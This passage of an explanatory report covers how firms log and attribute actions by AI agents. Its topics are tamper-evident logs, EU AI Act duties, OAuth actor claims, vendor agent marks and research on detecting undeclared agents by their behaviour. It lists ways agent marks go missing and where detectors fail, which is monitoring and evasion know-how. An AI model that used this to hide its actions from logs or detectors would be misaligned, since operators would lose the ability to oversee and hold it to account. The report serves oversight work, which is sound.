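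Such detailed records create a privacy problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to be able to register only a digest of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. Registration would still reveal when an interaction took place. A bare digest can also expose short content. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly calculate the digest of every one, so the software would have to add random text before calculating the digest.

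The identifiers that connect the records are a further risk because they could let different services link one person's activities. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they want to keep secret from their employer. No single company necessarily needs all of this information, but someone could assemble it from linked records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to link the services' records.

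### The standing of the proposal

The architecture is far from being a standard. The September version is an individual draft, which means no IETF working group has adopted it. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it. The field names in its sample records are placeholders.

In May 2026 Kühlewind submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for the IETF to hold a "birds of a feather" session, an exploratory meeting about whether a topic deserves a working group. Kühlewind wrote that existing systems cannot consistently show, across organisations, who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

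The IETF held an AUDIT session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Flanagan mentions the session as part of a wider discussion at the meeting about how to identify AI agents. No decision on forming a working group appears to have become public by early December 2026. Operators therefore cannot yet buy products that follow an agreed IETF format for these records, but they can already use hash chains and outside copies.

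### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so the trade supplier would be the deployer under the Act, though not in Chan and colleagues' terminology.

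Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough for an accountant who asks in March about a change made in November, but not for one who first sees the change eleven months after it was made.

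These articles deal most directly with retention. Article 12 covers events relevant to particular purposes, which may not include everything an agent does. None of the three articles requires logs to be hash-chained or kept by an independent party. Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If the vendor holds all the logs, the duty to keep them falls on the vendor, which has the most to lose if the logs show a fault.

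The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. The Act's requirement to tell people when they are interacting with an AI was not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026, but it does not oblige anyone to keep logs.

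Most office agents will still fall outside the logging rules after 2027. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Answering routine mail, filing documents and entering purchase invoices do not fall under any of them.

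However, the classification depends on what a system is for, so the same agent could move into a listed area if the trade supplier gave it different work. Sorting job applications would bring it under employment. Deciding which self-employed plumbers may buy on credit would probably bring it under essential services, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. If the vendor had not sold the agent for such work, the trade supplier could become the provider under the Act and would then have to ensure that the agent was able to produce the logs.

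## Recording whether a person or an agent acted

A log can be complete and unaltered and still not show who made a change. The agent shares the office manager's login, so Monday's entry in the accounting package lists only the manager's name.

### Three questions about one action

Attribution means establishing which person or agent carried out an action, and on whose authority. A log entry has to answer three questions to provide it:

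- Which identity signed in? An identity is an account that a system recognises, such as the manager's login.
- What carried out the action? It could be a person at a keyboard, an agent, or a simpler program such as a scheduled import.
- Who authorised it?

The answers can all differ. If the firm's director had told the agent on Friday to keep supplier details up to date, the agent would have made Monday's change through the manager's login and on the director's authority.

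A shared login is enough to answer only the first question. It shows that somebody or something had the manager's password, or a session opened with it. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from Auth0, which sells login services, notes that a traditional audit log can make it appear that "user X did Y" when an agent did it. The log is not enough to answer the third question either, because the manager's right to edit suppliers does not mean the manager asked the agent to edit this one.

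Other evidence can sometimes indicate whether a person or an agent acted. The trade supplier's agent runs on the vendor's machines, so its requests reach the accounting package from a different network address than the manager's. If the package stores addresses, the one recorded for the 16:12 entry would suggest that the agent made it. The address would not help if the agent worked in the manager's own browser, because the two would share it.

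### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways an agent can act for a person. It is an IETF standard that extends OAuth, the usual method for giving one program limited access to another without handing over a password.

In impersonation, the agent receives some or all of a person's rights and is indistinguishable from that person wherever those rights apply. The term does not imply deceit. The manager may have arranged it, and may have limited it to certain tasks or to a single use. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can see that it is acting for someone else. Monday's change would look like this in each case:

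| Arrangement | Log line |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 16:12:05; user, office manager; supplier 2217; bank details changed |
| Delegation | 16:12:05; user, office manager; acted through, office-assistant; supplier 2217; bank details changed |

With the second line, the manager would know on Tuesday morning that the agent had made the change, but would still have to find out why.

An agent can also act on its own account, which is neither impersonation nor delegation. The log then identifies the agent but no person, so the firm needs another record of who set it up and what it was supposed to do.

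### How a token identifies both the person and the agent

A token is a set of statements, called claims, that a program presents with a request in place of a password. The issuer usually signs it so that the receiving system can detect forgery. If the trade supplier's systems supported token exchange, Monday's change would involve six steps:

1. The manager signs in to the firm's identity provider and receives a token about the manager. It can include a `may_act` claim, which states that the agent is allowed to act for the manager.
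2. The agent's software signs in with the agent's own credentials and receives a token about the agent.
3. The software sends both tokens to the provider and asks for a new one to use at the accounting package. The manager's token is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token".
4. The provider checks both tokens, along with the `may_act` claim if there is one, and issues the new token.
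5. The software attaches the new token to its `update_supplier` request.
6. The accounting package checks the token, changes the bank details and writes a log entry with both names.

The main claims in the new token would be:

```
{
  "aud": "accounting-package",
  "scope": "suppliers:write",
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The `aud` claim shows which system the token is for, and `scope` shows what it permits. The first `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the current actor, here the agent. The token would also carry an expiry time, which is an hour after issue in the standard's example of delegation.

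If the software sends only the manager's token in step 3, the new token has no `act` claim and the result is impersonation. Even if the software sends both tokens, the provider can choose under the standard whether to put both names in the new one. A customer therefore can't predict what the log line will look like just from a vendor's statement that its agent "uses OAuth".

The last step depends on the maker of the accounting package, because the standard covers how programs request and receive tokens but not what the receiving system writes in its log. If the log has a single user field that the package fills from the first `sub`, the entry will look the same as it would under impersonation, even though the agent identified itself correctly at every earlier step. By Tuesday the token has expired, and perhaps nobody kept a copy. The identity provider's log may show that the provider issued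 a token to the agent at 16:11. That would prove the agent could have edited suppliers during the next hour, but it wouldn't show which edits the agent made.

Systems also differ in which field identifies the agent and which identifies the person. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a custom token with the agent in `sub` and the person in a claim called `onBehalfOf`. A package that copied only `sub` from this token would record the agent but not the person.

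The `act` claim also does not show that the actor is an AI. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the actor is an administrator or an ordinary web service. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal to the IETF, that existing standards do not define a consistent way to classify actors. To label the entry as an agent's, the accounting package would need a recognisable name or a list of the firm's agents.

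Many systems do not accept such tokens. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials to agents, raised this on an IETF mailing list in May 2026. Some shopping sites recognise customers only by a session cookie, a value that the browser sends after the customer signs in. When a customer's agent uses that session, the cookie contains nothing about the agent.

### How current products mark agents

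Entra is Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins. A firm can give an agent its own identity there, and Entra's audit log then marks it with an `agentType` property. The value is `agenticAppInstance` for a running agent, `agentIDuser` for an agent's own user account, and `notAgentic` for ordinary people and programs. The log records creating an account for an agent as "Add user", as it would for a new employee, so some entries would be easy to misread without this property. Administrators can also filter the sign-in log by "Is Agent". A program that fetches the audit log has to send an extra header to receive the value `agentIDuser`, so an exported copy may lack that value.

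AWS warns customers against letting agents reuse people's credentials, because the audit log then doesn't show whether a person or an agent acted. It recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a name such as `agent-role-` followed by the agent's name, and a tag that marks the role as an agent's. The tag does not appear in every kind of log entry, so AWS advises investigators to search by role name first. It also treats separate identities and separate permissions as different measures. An agent with its own identity but all of a manager's rights would be easy to identify in the log, but it could do as much damage as one using the manager's credentials.

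Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes how the monitoring software company records its own agents' actions. When an agent acts for a person, the agent's details go in the user field and the person's details go in a "delegator" field. The entry also shows whether the agent acted in interactive mode, where a user was present and approved the action, or in autonomous mode, where no user was involved. An administrator who searches only the user field for an employee's ID will miss everything agents did for that employee.

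Datadog's log identifies only some agent activity. It records both the person's name and the agent's when someone uses Datadog's chat agent on the full chat page, but not yet when they use the smaller panel inside other pages. Activity by other companies' agents, or by agents that customers build themselves, looks the same in the log as ordinary use of an access key. A search for agent activity may therefore miss some of it, with no sign that anything is missing.

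Programmers have a simpler convention. They save changes to code as commits, each with a short message, and can credit a second author by adding a line to the message that begins "Co-authored-by". Anthropic's Claude Code adds such a line by default, with the name of the model. Users can change the wording in a setting, or leave the setting empty to remove the line. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), commits made with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carried no sign of AI involvement until early 2026. They now have a co-author line, which users can remove in the same way. Because the line is plain text, a person can delete it from an agent's commit or add it to their own.

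Agents also visit websites outside the firm, for example to check a price in the valve manufacturer's online shop. They can identify themselves there using a protocol called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which an IETF working group has adopted. The agent's provider keeps a private key for making digital signatures and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent's software signs each request and includes the address. The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then log the address as the sender's identifier.

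A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature may also be weak evidence of a particular action. The simplest permitted signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature for any other page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Agents can limit the signature to one page, but it covers the content of an order, such as the quantity, only if the software adds a digest of that content.

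Signing is voluntary, and most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a machine. Website operators have to look at behaviour to recognise agents that do not identify themselves.

An agent cannot normally remove a mark that the receiving system writes, but the people who set the agent up can often avoid the mark altogether:

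| Mark | Who adds it | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| `agentType` in Entra | Microsoft's service | The operator lets the agent use a person's login |
| Agent's role name at AWS | The operator | The operator reuses a person's role or ignores the naming rule |
| Agent and delegator fields | Datadog | The user works through the small chat panel or an outside agent |
| Co-author line on a commit | The coding agent | The user changes a setting or edits the message |
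| Web Bot Auth signature | The agent's software | The agent's provider or operator chooses not to sign |

### How many firms can tell the difference

Survey figures on whether organisations can tell agents' activity from people's come mainly from companies that sell identity products. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not do so clearly. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026 and analysed them itself. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

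The 68% figure may overstate the problem. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes this group as those who could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, so some of them may be able to do so fairly well. If so, the survey firmly shows only that about 73 respondents, the other 32%, were very confident they could.

In the same survey, 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity and 12% were unsure. With the 52% that used an application's identity, the answers add up to 174%, so many organisations must use several arrangements. A firm may have given nine agents their own accounts and still be unable to tell whether the manager or an agent made the entries under the manager's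 name, because the tenth agent uses the manager's login.

A second survey, which Cloud Security Alliance (2026) conducted for the identity company Strata Identity, found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. This is only indirect evidence about attribution, since a firm could fail such an audit for giving its agents too many permissions. Both figures should be applied with caution to a firm like the trade supplier. The Aembit survey drew on IT and security professionals, and a firm of twelve people may employ none.

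### Hard cases

Suppose the agent writes a reply to a customer and the manager clicks "send". If the click sends the message from the manager's own mail program, the manager carried out the action and the agent only wrote the text. If the click tells the agent's software to send it, the agent carried out the action with the manager's approval. The customer receives the same message either way, and the manager may not know which happened.

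A record of the approval helps if it identifies the text that the manager approved. In a process Auth0 describes, the agent's software requests permission for a sensitive action, the user gets a prompt on their phone, and the software receives a token only if the user agrees. The log shows the request and whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire. Auth0 advises developers to attach the same ID to the approval and to the action that follows. These records don't show whether the manager read the message before approving it.

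The opposite error can occur when a person types inside the agent's session. An agent working in a browser might get stuck on the supplier page, and the manager might take over and type the new account number. The accounting package would attribute the change to the agent, because the session and its token stay the same whoever is typing. The agent's software should therefore record when the manager took control and when the agent resumed. If the manager had control from 16:11:50 to 16:12:20, the change at 16:12:05 was the manager's. Making the change under the manager's own login would be cleaner still. If the manager instead types an instruction to the agent, such as "change the account number for supplier 2217", the agent makes the change, and the record needs to include the instruction.

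When an agent starts a second agent, a token can list both. Jones and colleagues allow one `act` claim inside another, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. If the trade supplier's agent passed the letter to a specialist agent for supplier records, the token would show the manager as the subject, the specialist as the current actor and the office assistant in the nested claim. Of the listed actors, the accounting package may use only the current one to decide whether to allow the request. The earlier ones are included for information.

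This works only if each exchange preserves the names from the one before. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain, and proposes six ways to do it. On AWS, an agent that takes on a second agent's role directly can put its own name in the session name, which the log records. When the agents communicate through AWS's hosting service for agents, each has a separate session, so the operator needs a shared ID to connect the sessions.

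A name may also be too general. Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed how OAuth identifiers do not clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the vendor runs twenty copies of the supplier-records agent, the software's name does not show which copy acted. Entra addresses this by giving each agent its own identity and linking that identity to a "blueprint", a template that several agents may share.

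The last case is an employee who changes a supplier's bank details to their own and blames the agent. If the two share a login, the accounting package's log can't show whether this is true. If they have separate identities, an entry under the employee's login is strong evidence against the employee, as long as the agent could not have used that login. AWS recommends rules that prevent agents from taking on people's roles, mainly for security, but these rules also make the excuse less believable. The firm also has to protect the agent's credentials from employees, or one of them could sign in as the agent.

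Separate identities do not settle every such claim. If the employee says that a thief had their password, the log would need more detail about the sign-in, such as whether someone confirmed it on the employee's phone. If the employee told the agent to make the change, the agent did make it, and only the recorded instruction shows who was responsible. The vendor's trace may also contain no matching tool call, but that is weaker evidence than the login because software can lose spans without warning.

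The records for these cases should contain the following:

| Case | Signed in | Carried out the action | Authorised it | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, manager sends from own mail program | Manager | Manager | Manager | The agent wrote the draft; any edits by the manager |
| Agent drafts, manager approves, agent sends | Agent, for the manager | Agent | Manager | Time of approval and the exact text approved |
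| Manager types in the agent's session | Agent, for the manager | Manager | Manager | When the manager took over and when the agent resumed |
| Agent starts a second agent | Second agent, for the manager | Second agent | Manager | The first agent and what it requested |
| Employee makes a change and blames the agent | Employee | Employee | Nobody | How the employee signed in; any instruction to the agent |

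### Permission and privacy

A record of who acted may not show whether the action was permitted. Flanagan argued in December 2026 that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A system can also confirm that an agent has authority without knowing which person granted it. Identifying agents may be unnecessary if the purpose is to decide which requests to accept.

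This is a good argument against treating an agent's name as a permission, but the name is still needed after the agent has acted. When £18,400 has gone to the wrong account, the trade supplier has to know whether to question the manager, the vendor or the bank. Flanagan accepts this, and considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The log should therefore record the authority the agent acted under as well as its name. The `scope` claim in Monday's token would show only that the agent was allowed to edit suppliers. The instruction and the letter are needed to establish whether anyone wanted this edit.

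Flanagan is also concerned that identifying an agent can expose the person behind it, particularly if several services can link their records. Someone might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without telling current clients. Records of the agent's actions can reveal what the person wanted, what constraints they faced and which decisions they were willing to leave to the agent.

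Part of the answer is to identify the agent without identifying its user. Meunier and Major advise that signing keys should represent a role, a company or an automated service, never an individual. They also advise providers to avoid permanent identifiers where they can. Jones and colleagues want tokens to contain as little personal data as possible, and mention replacing the user's name with a pseudonym. The trade supplier could send a different pseudonym to each outside website and keep the list that links these pseudonyms to the manager. The valve manufacturer could then report a problem with a particular order, but only the trade supplier could find out whose instruction led to it.

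There is less privacy to protect inside the firm, because the accounting package already records the manager's name. Adding the agent's name mostly reveals how much work the manager delegates to it, and some employees may not want their employer to count that. Pseudonyms and company keys protect privacy least when the company is one person. If a self-employed plumber's agent signs requests with the business's own key, the key identifies the plumber on every site the agent visits. A key that the vendor uses for all its customers would avoid this, but it would identify only the vendor whose agent made the request.

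## Recognising an undeclared agent by its behaviour

Separate accounts, tokens and signatures identify an agent only if somebody has set them up. Suppose the office manager had installed an assistant as a browser extension, told nobody, and let it update suppliers in the accounting package. The extension would work inside the manager's session, so the package's log would list its changes as the manager's. The same problem arises at the valve manufacturer's online shop when an agent visits without signing its requests. In both cases, whoever runs the site can only examine how the visitor connects and behaves.

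The site's owner must have collected this evidence at the time. A log line such as "16:12:05; supplier 2217; bank details changed" does not show how the new account number got into the field. The package's maker could find out on Tuesday only if a script in its pages had recorded keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movements on Monday.

### Network, browser and behavioural fingerprints

A fingerprint is a set of characteristics typical of one kind of visitor. A network fingerprint comes from how the visitor's software sets up its connection. Before encryption begins, the software sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. The list depends on the software, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code. The visitor's network address is also network evidence.

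A browser fingerprint is a set of device details that a script on the page reads, such as screen size, fonts, plug-ins and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern of typing, scrolling, pointing or timing, and it takes longer to collect because the visitor has to do something first.

Network fingerprints are least useful when the agent runs on its user's own computer. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents and several older automation tools to test sites. Agents running locally had their user's network address, and their JA4 codes were often the same as those of an ordinary Chrome browser used by a person. Agents running in the cloud were easier to recognise because most had a code that no other tool in the study produced. An extension in the office manager's browser would resemble the manager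 in network address and JA4 code, and would share most of the manager's browser fingerprint, so behaviour would be the main remaining difference.

### The FP-Agent experiment

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tests whether behaviour can separate agents from people, and from one another. The seven browsing agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to a website the researchers had built, and 56 students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers. Every visitor had a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

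The visitors did three tasks. They booked a flight through a multi-page form, searched a shop for keyboards under $50 and put three in a basket, and read a forum discussion and posted a summary. The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones from the recordings. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to the human group.

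They measured its success with precision, recall and the F1 score. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of the cases it should find that it does find. Suppose 100 agents visit a site and a detector flags 90 visits, of which 72 really are by agents. Its precision is 72/90, or 0.80, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

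F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.80 × 0.72) / 1.52 ≈ 0.76

An F1 of 1 means the detector missed nothing and raised no false alerts. With several classes, researchers usually calculate F1 for each and average the results.

FP-Agent's F1 was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.999 with behavioural features alone and 1.000 with both. With browser features alone, the classifier mainly confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another, rather than students with agents. These three agents reported identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but because the students used their own computers, Wang and colleagues warn that a person and an agent could share one outside the experiment. A shared fingerprint would be likely with the manager's extension, which runs in the browser the manager also uses.

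Fayolle and colleagues had more success with browser features, reaching an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for network addresses and 0.42 for JA4 codes. They also collected details such as the permissions the browser grants, and this may explain some of the difference. Their human visits came from only two laptops.

### Signs in typing, scrolling and pointing

The most informative single feature in the combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted anything. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, even in sessions where it reported running on a Mac, on which the shortcut is Cmd+V. Atlas and Comet triggered a paste without pressing the usual keys for it. Other agents produced keystrokes, but much faster than any typist:

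| Visitor | How text usually entered a field | Mean gap between keys | Mean time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | All at once, except the last 20 characters, which it typed | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | All at once, or typing when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
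| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | none | 67 ms |
| Comet | Triggering a paste | none | 3 ms |
| Atlas | Triggering a paste | none | none |

When typing an eight-digit account number, the seven gaps between keystrokes would add up to about 0.84 seconds for an average student and 0.07 seconds for Skyvern. The students' gaps also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with at most one millisecond for any agent.

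Some of these patterns come from the programs' code. Skyvern's code contains the 20-character rule and a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys, close to the measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds, but the site recorded 5.3, probably because the browser queued keystrokes and processed them in bursts. The same agent might therefore show a different rhythm on a faster or busier computer.

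Agents also scrolled in jumps. Some moved straight to the element they needed in zero milliseconds, probably because they had read the page's code and knew where the element was. Others made several short jumps, which suggests they looked at a screenshot after each one. The students' scrolling generally lasted longer and varied more, although ChatGPT Agent on average scrolled further and for longer than the students.

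Pointer movement distinguished the agents from people most clearly. A person moves the pointer to a button in a continuous stream of small movements, whereas the agents produced a single movement event at the target and clicked immediately. Corrections were less useful, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students pressed delete or backspace.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

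Wang and colleagues also put their site behind the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. With both of its AI bot controls switched on, Cloudflare fully blocked one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself.

The contrast with FP-Agent's seven out of seven is less striking than it looks, because FP-Agent was trained on hundreds of sessions from each agent and the test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products. Cloudflare has since introduced Precursor, which analyses a visitor's interactions throughout a session (Xu and Li, 2026, *Proof-of-Agentness*). Even so, a small website relying on the free controls would have missed most of these agents.

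### MARK and the first few requests

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and network evidence in a system called MARK. They tested it on six agent frameworks: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each made 30 runs through seven small test pages. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers provided a further comparison.

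MARK uses four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, the set-up of the encrypted connection, the headers sent with each request, and behaviour on the page. Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each:

| Evidence | Accuracy over all classes | F1 for people | F1 for the Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Connection set-up | 77% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
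| Request headers | 82% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four combined | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which do not run scripts on the page. Gemini has zeros because its connections and headers were almost identical to those of the Claude and ChatGPT agents, but the three could be told apart by their behaviour on the page.

The perfect scores apply to complete sessions. When the classifier had seen only the first three requests, its average F1 was just over 0.6. By then a site has the visitor's headers and connection details, but little or no typing or pointing data. FP-Agent's combined score also took roughly a minute to level off, and its behavioural score took about three. An agent with a single job could finish sooner. The run that changed the valve manufacturer's bank details took 58 seconds, so such a detector might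 have produced a firm result only after the change.

Some of MARK's accuracy may also be specific to the test. MARK's behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run. A classifier could learn to recognise agents by that omission, which would not help on another site.

### How far these results reach

The human samples are small and uniform. FP-Agent's participants were all undergraduates, who probably type faster and more confidently than many office workers. MARK's 30 participants all used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. This kept the participants' own addresses out of the data, but the network features may have identified the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could reveal the source, the F1 score for identifying people from connection set-up fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural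 score stayed at 1.00, but a classifier that misjudged one person in ten would still get 30 out of 30 right about 4% of the time.

Training and test sessions also came from the same set-up. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their sessions for testing, but each student contributed nine or ten sessions, so most students probably appeared in both the training and test sets. Xu and Li used a stricter split, training four classifiers on eight people and testing them on four others. All four classifiers correctly labelled the 24 human visits in the test. This supports the basic distinction between people and software, though four people is a very small sample.

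When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behavioural features alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task was left out. Adding browser features raised the score above 0.93 again. But the locally run agents used the same few computers in every task, so those features would be less helpful on computers absent from the training data.

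FP-Agent and MARK can only assign their existing classes, so they have to label a new agent as another agent or as human. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an agent based on Claude. Three classed 30%, 35% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth classed none as human, though the researchers think it succeeded by coincidence. After they added a class for agents, their classifiers missed none.

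The same study raises the possibility that such detectors recognise automation software rather than AI. Its agent controlled Chrome through Playwright, a program for automating browsers. The detector still caught every agent without its four measures of pausing, although Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to reveal themselves by pausing while the model worked out its next step. Two other measures were enough, namely how often the pointer moved and how much the length of clicks varied. Both reflect how the automation software produces clicks and movements, so a company that uses Playwright to run scripted checks of its own ordering page would probably leave similar signs with no model involved. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, which is also unlike office work, although the result held when the researchers removed features that depended on the task.

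People can leave the same signs. An office manager who copies an account number from a letter would be sensible to paste it, because retyping risks a wrong digit, and pasting produces the feature FP-Agent ranked highest. The experiment's tasks gave visitors little to copy, since the flight form accepted made-up traveller and payment details. Password managers and browser autofill also enter text without keystrokes.

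Assistive software is a more serious problem. Dictation programs enter whole phrases at once, and people who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader may never move a pointer. Neither FP-Agent nor MARK reports results for such users, so these studies don't show how often the classifiers would mistake them for agents. Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised accessibility concerns about CAPTCHAs based on visitors' behaviour. A shop that blocked visitors for behaving like agents could shut out some disabled customers without realising it.

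Agents' behaviour also changes. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the FP-Agent experiment. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of any agent. Skyvern's makers could remove its 20-character pattern by editing a few lines of code, for reasons unrelated to detection. A user's instructions can also change how an agent behaves. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without keystrokes, but switched to typing when the forum task told it not to paste.

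Each session in FP-Agent and MARK came entirely from a person or entirely from an agent, but at the trade supplier the manager and the extension would take turns in one browser session, perhaps on one page. A classifier that summarised the whole session would mix the manager's slow typing with the extension's pasted text, and neither study measured how well a classifier handles such mixed sessions.

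Collecting the evidence also reduces employees' privacy. To catch an agent on the manager's login, the accounting package would have to record how everybody types and moves the pointer, and such data can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session.

### Agents that use a programming interface

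FP-Agent and MARK studied visitors to web pages, but the trade supplier's agent sends its requests to the accounting package's programming interface, which involves no page, keyboard or pointer. A table in Xu and Li's paper shows that a service can observe only the web requests of such a client, because the other signals require a browser to run the service's script. The service can still see the timing and number of requests, the network address, the name the client gives for itself, and whatever the connection set-up reveals.

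Timing can suggest that a visitor is an agent. In Xu and Li's shopping tasks, the typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripted bots. The agents' gaps were probably longer because a model needs time to produce each step. These figures come mostly from browsers, though, and the researchers consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter. It also varies unintentionally. In the MARK experiment, seven of the ChatGPT agent's 30 runs took around 700 seconds, much longer than the rest, apparently because the agent sat idle.

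A single run may contain too few requests to show a pattern. On Monday the accounting package received two from the agent, a search for the supplier at 16:11:42 and the update 22 seconds later, at 16:12:04. A person looking up a supplier and changing a field could easily take that long, and so could a slow script.

The volume of requests becomes informative over days or weeks. The agent's requests would come in small groups soon after messages arrived, including at night, whereas a scheduled import would run at the same hour each time and send its requests at an even pace. Hundreds of changes between midnight and six would probably come from software rather than an employee, but their number would not show whether the software contained a model. An agent can also write and run a short script, in which case forty supplier updates might arrive within a second and look exactly like an import.

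A network address in a data centre could belong to the vendor's agent, but it could also belong to the firm's payroll service or backup program. Not all cloud agents connect from data centres, either. Fayolle and colleagues found that two cloud agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, usually reached the test sites through household internet connections in the United States.

The sending software fills in the client name, which is a line of text in the request header. This is often the name of a general-purpose programming library that thousands of unrelated programs use. The connection set-up has the same weakness because it also reflects the library. Xu and Li found that bots and agents built on the same tools had identical network fingerprints.

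*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why behaviour alone cannot always reveal an undeclared agent. It divides what an observer can see of a program into its behaviour, such as the timing and number of its connections, and the identities involved, such as the names of the program and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity. One might call an AI model to choose its next step, while the other contacts an ordinary web service with the same timing. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input from both, so it must give both the same answer and will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the ordinary program.

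Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents and a set of harmless programs, including twins that behaved like the agents. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. A detector that also checked whether a program was connected to a known AI service flagged none of the twins, and found every agent in most of its runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and scripts are seldom exact twins, so a more detailed analysis of timing and volume might separate many of them.

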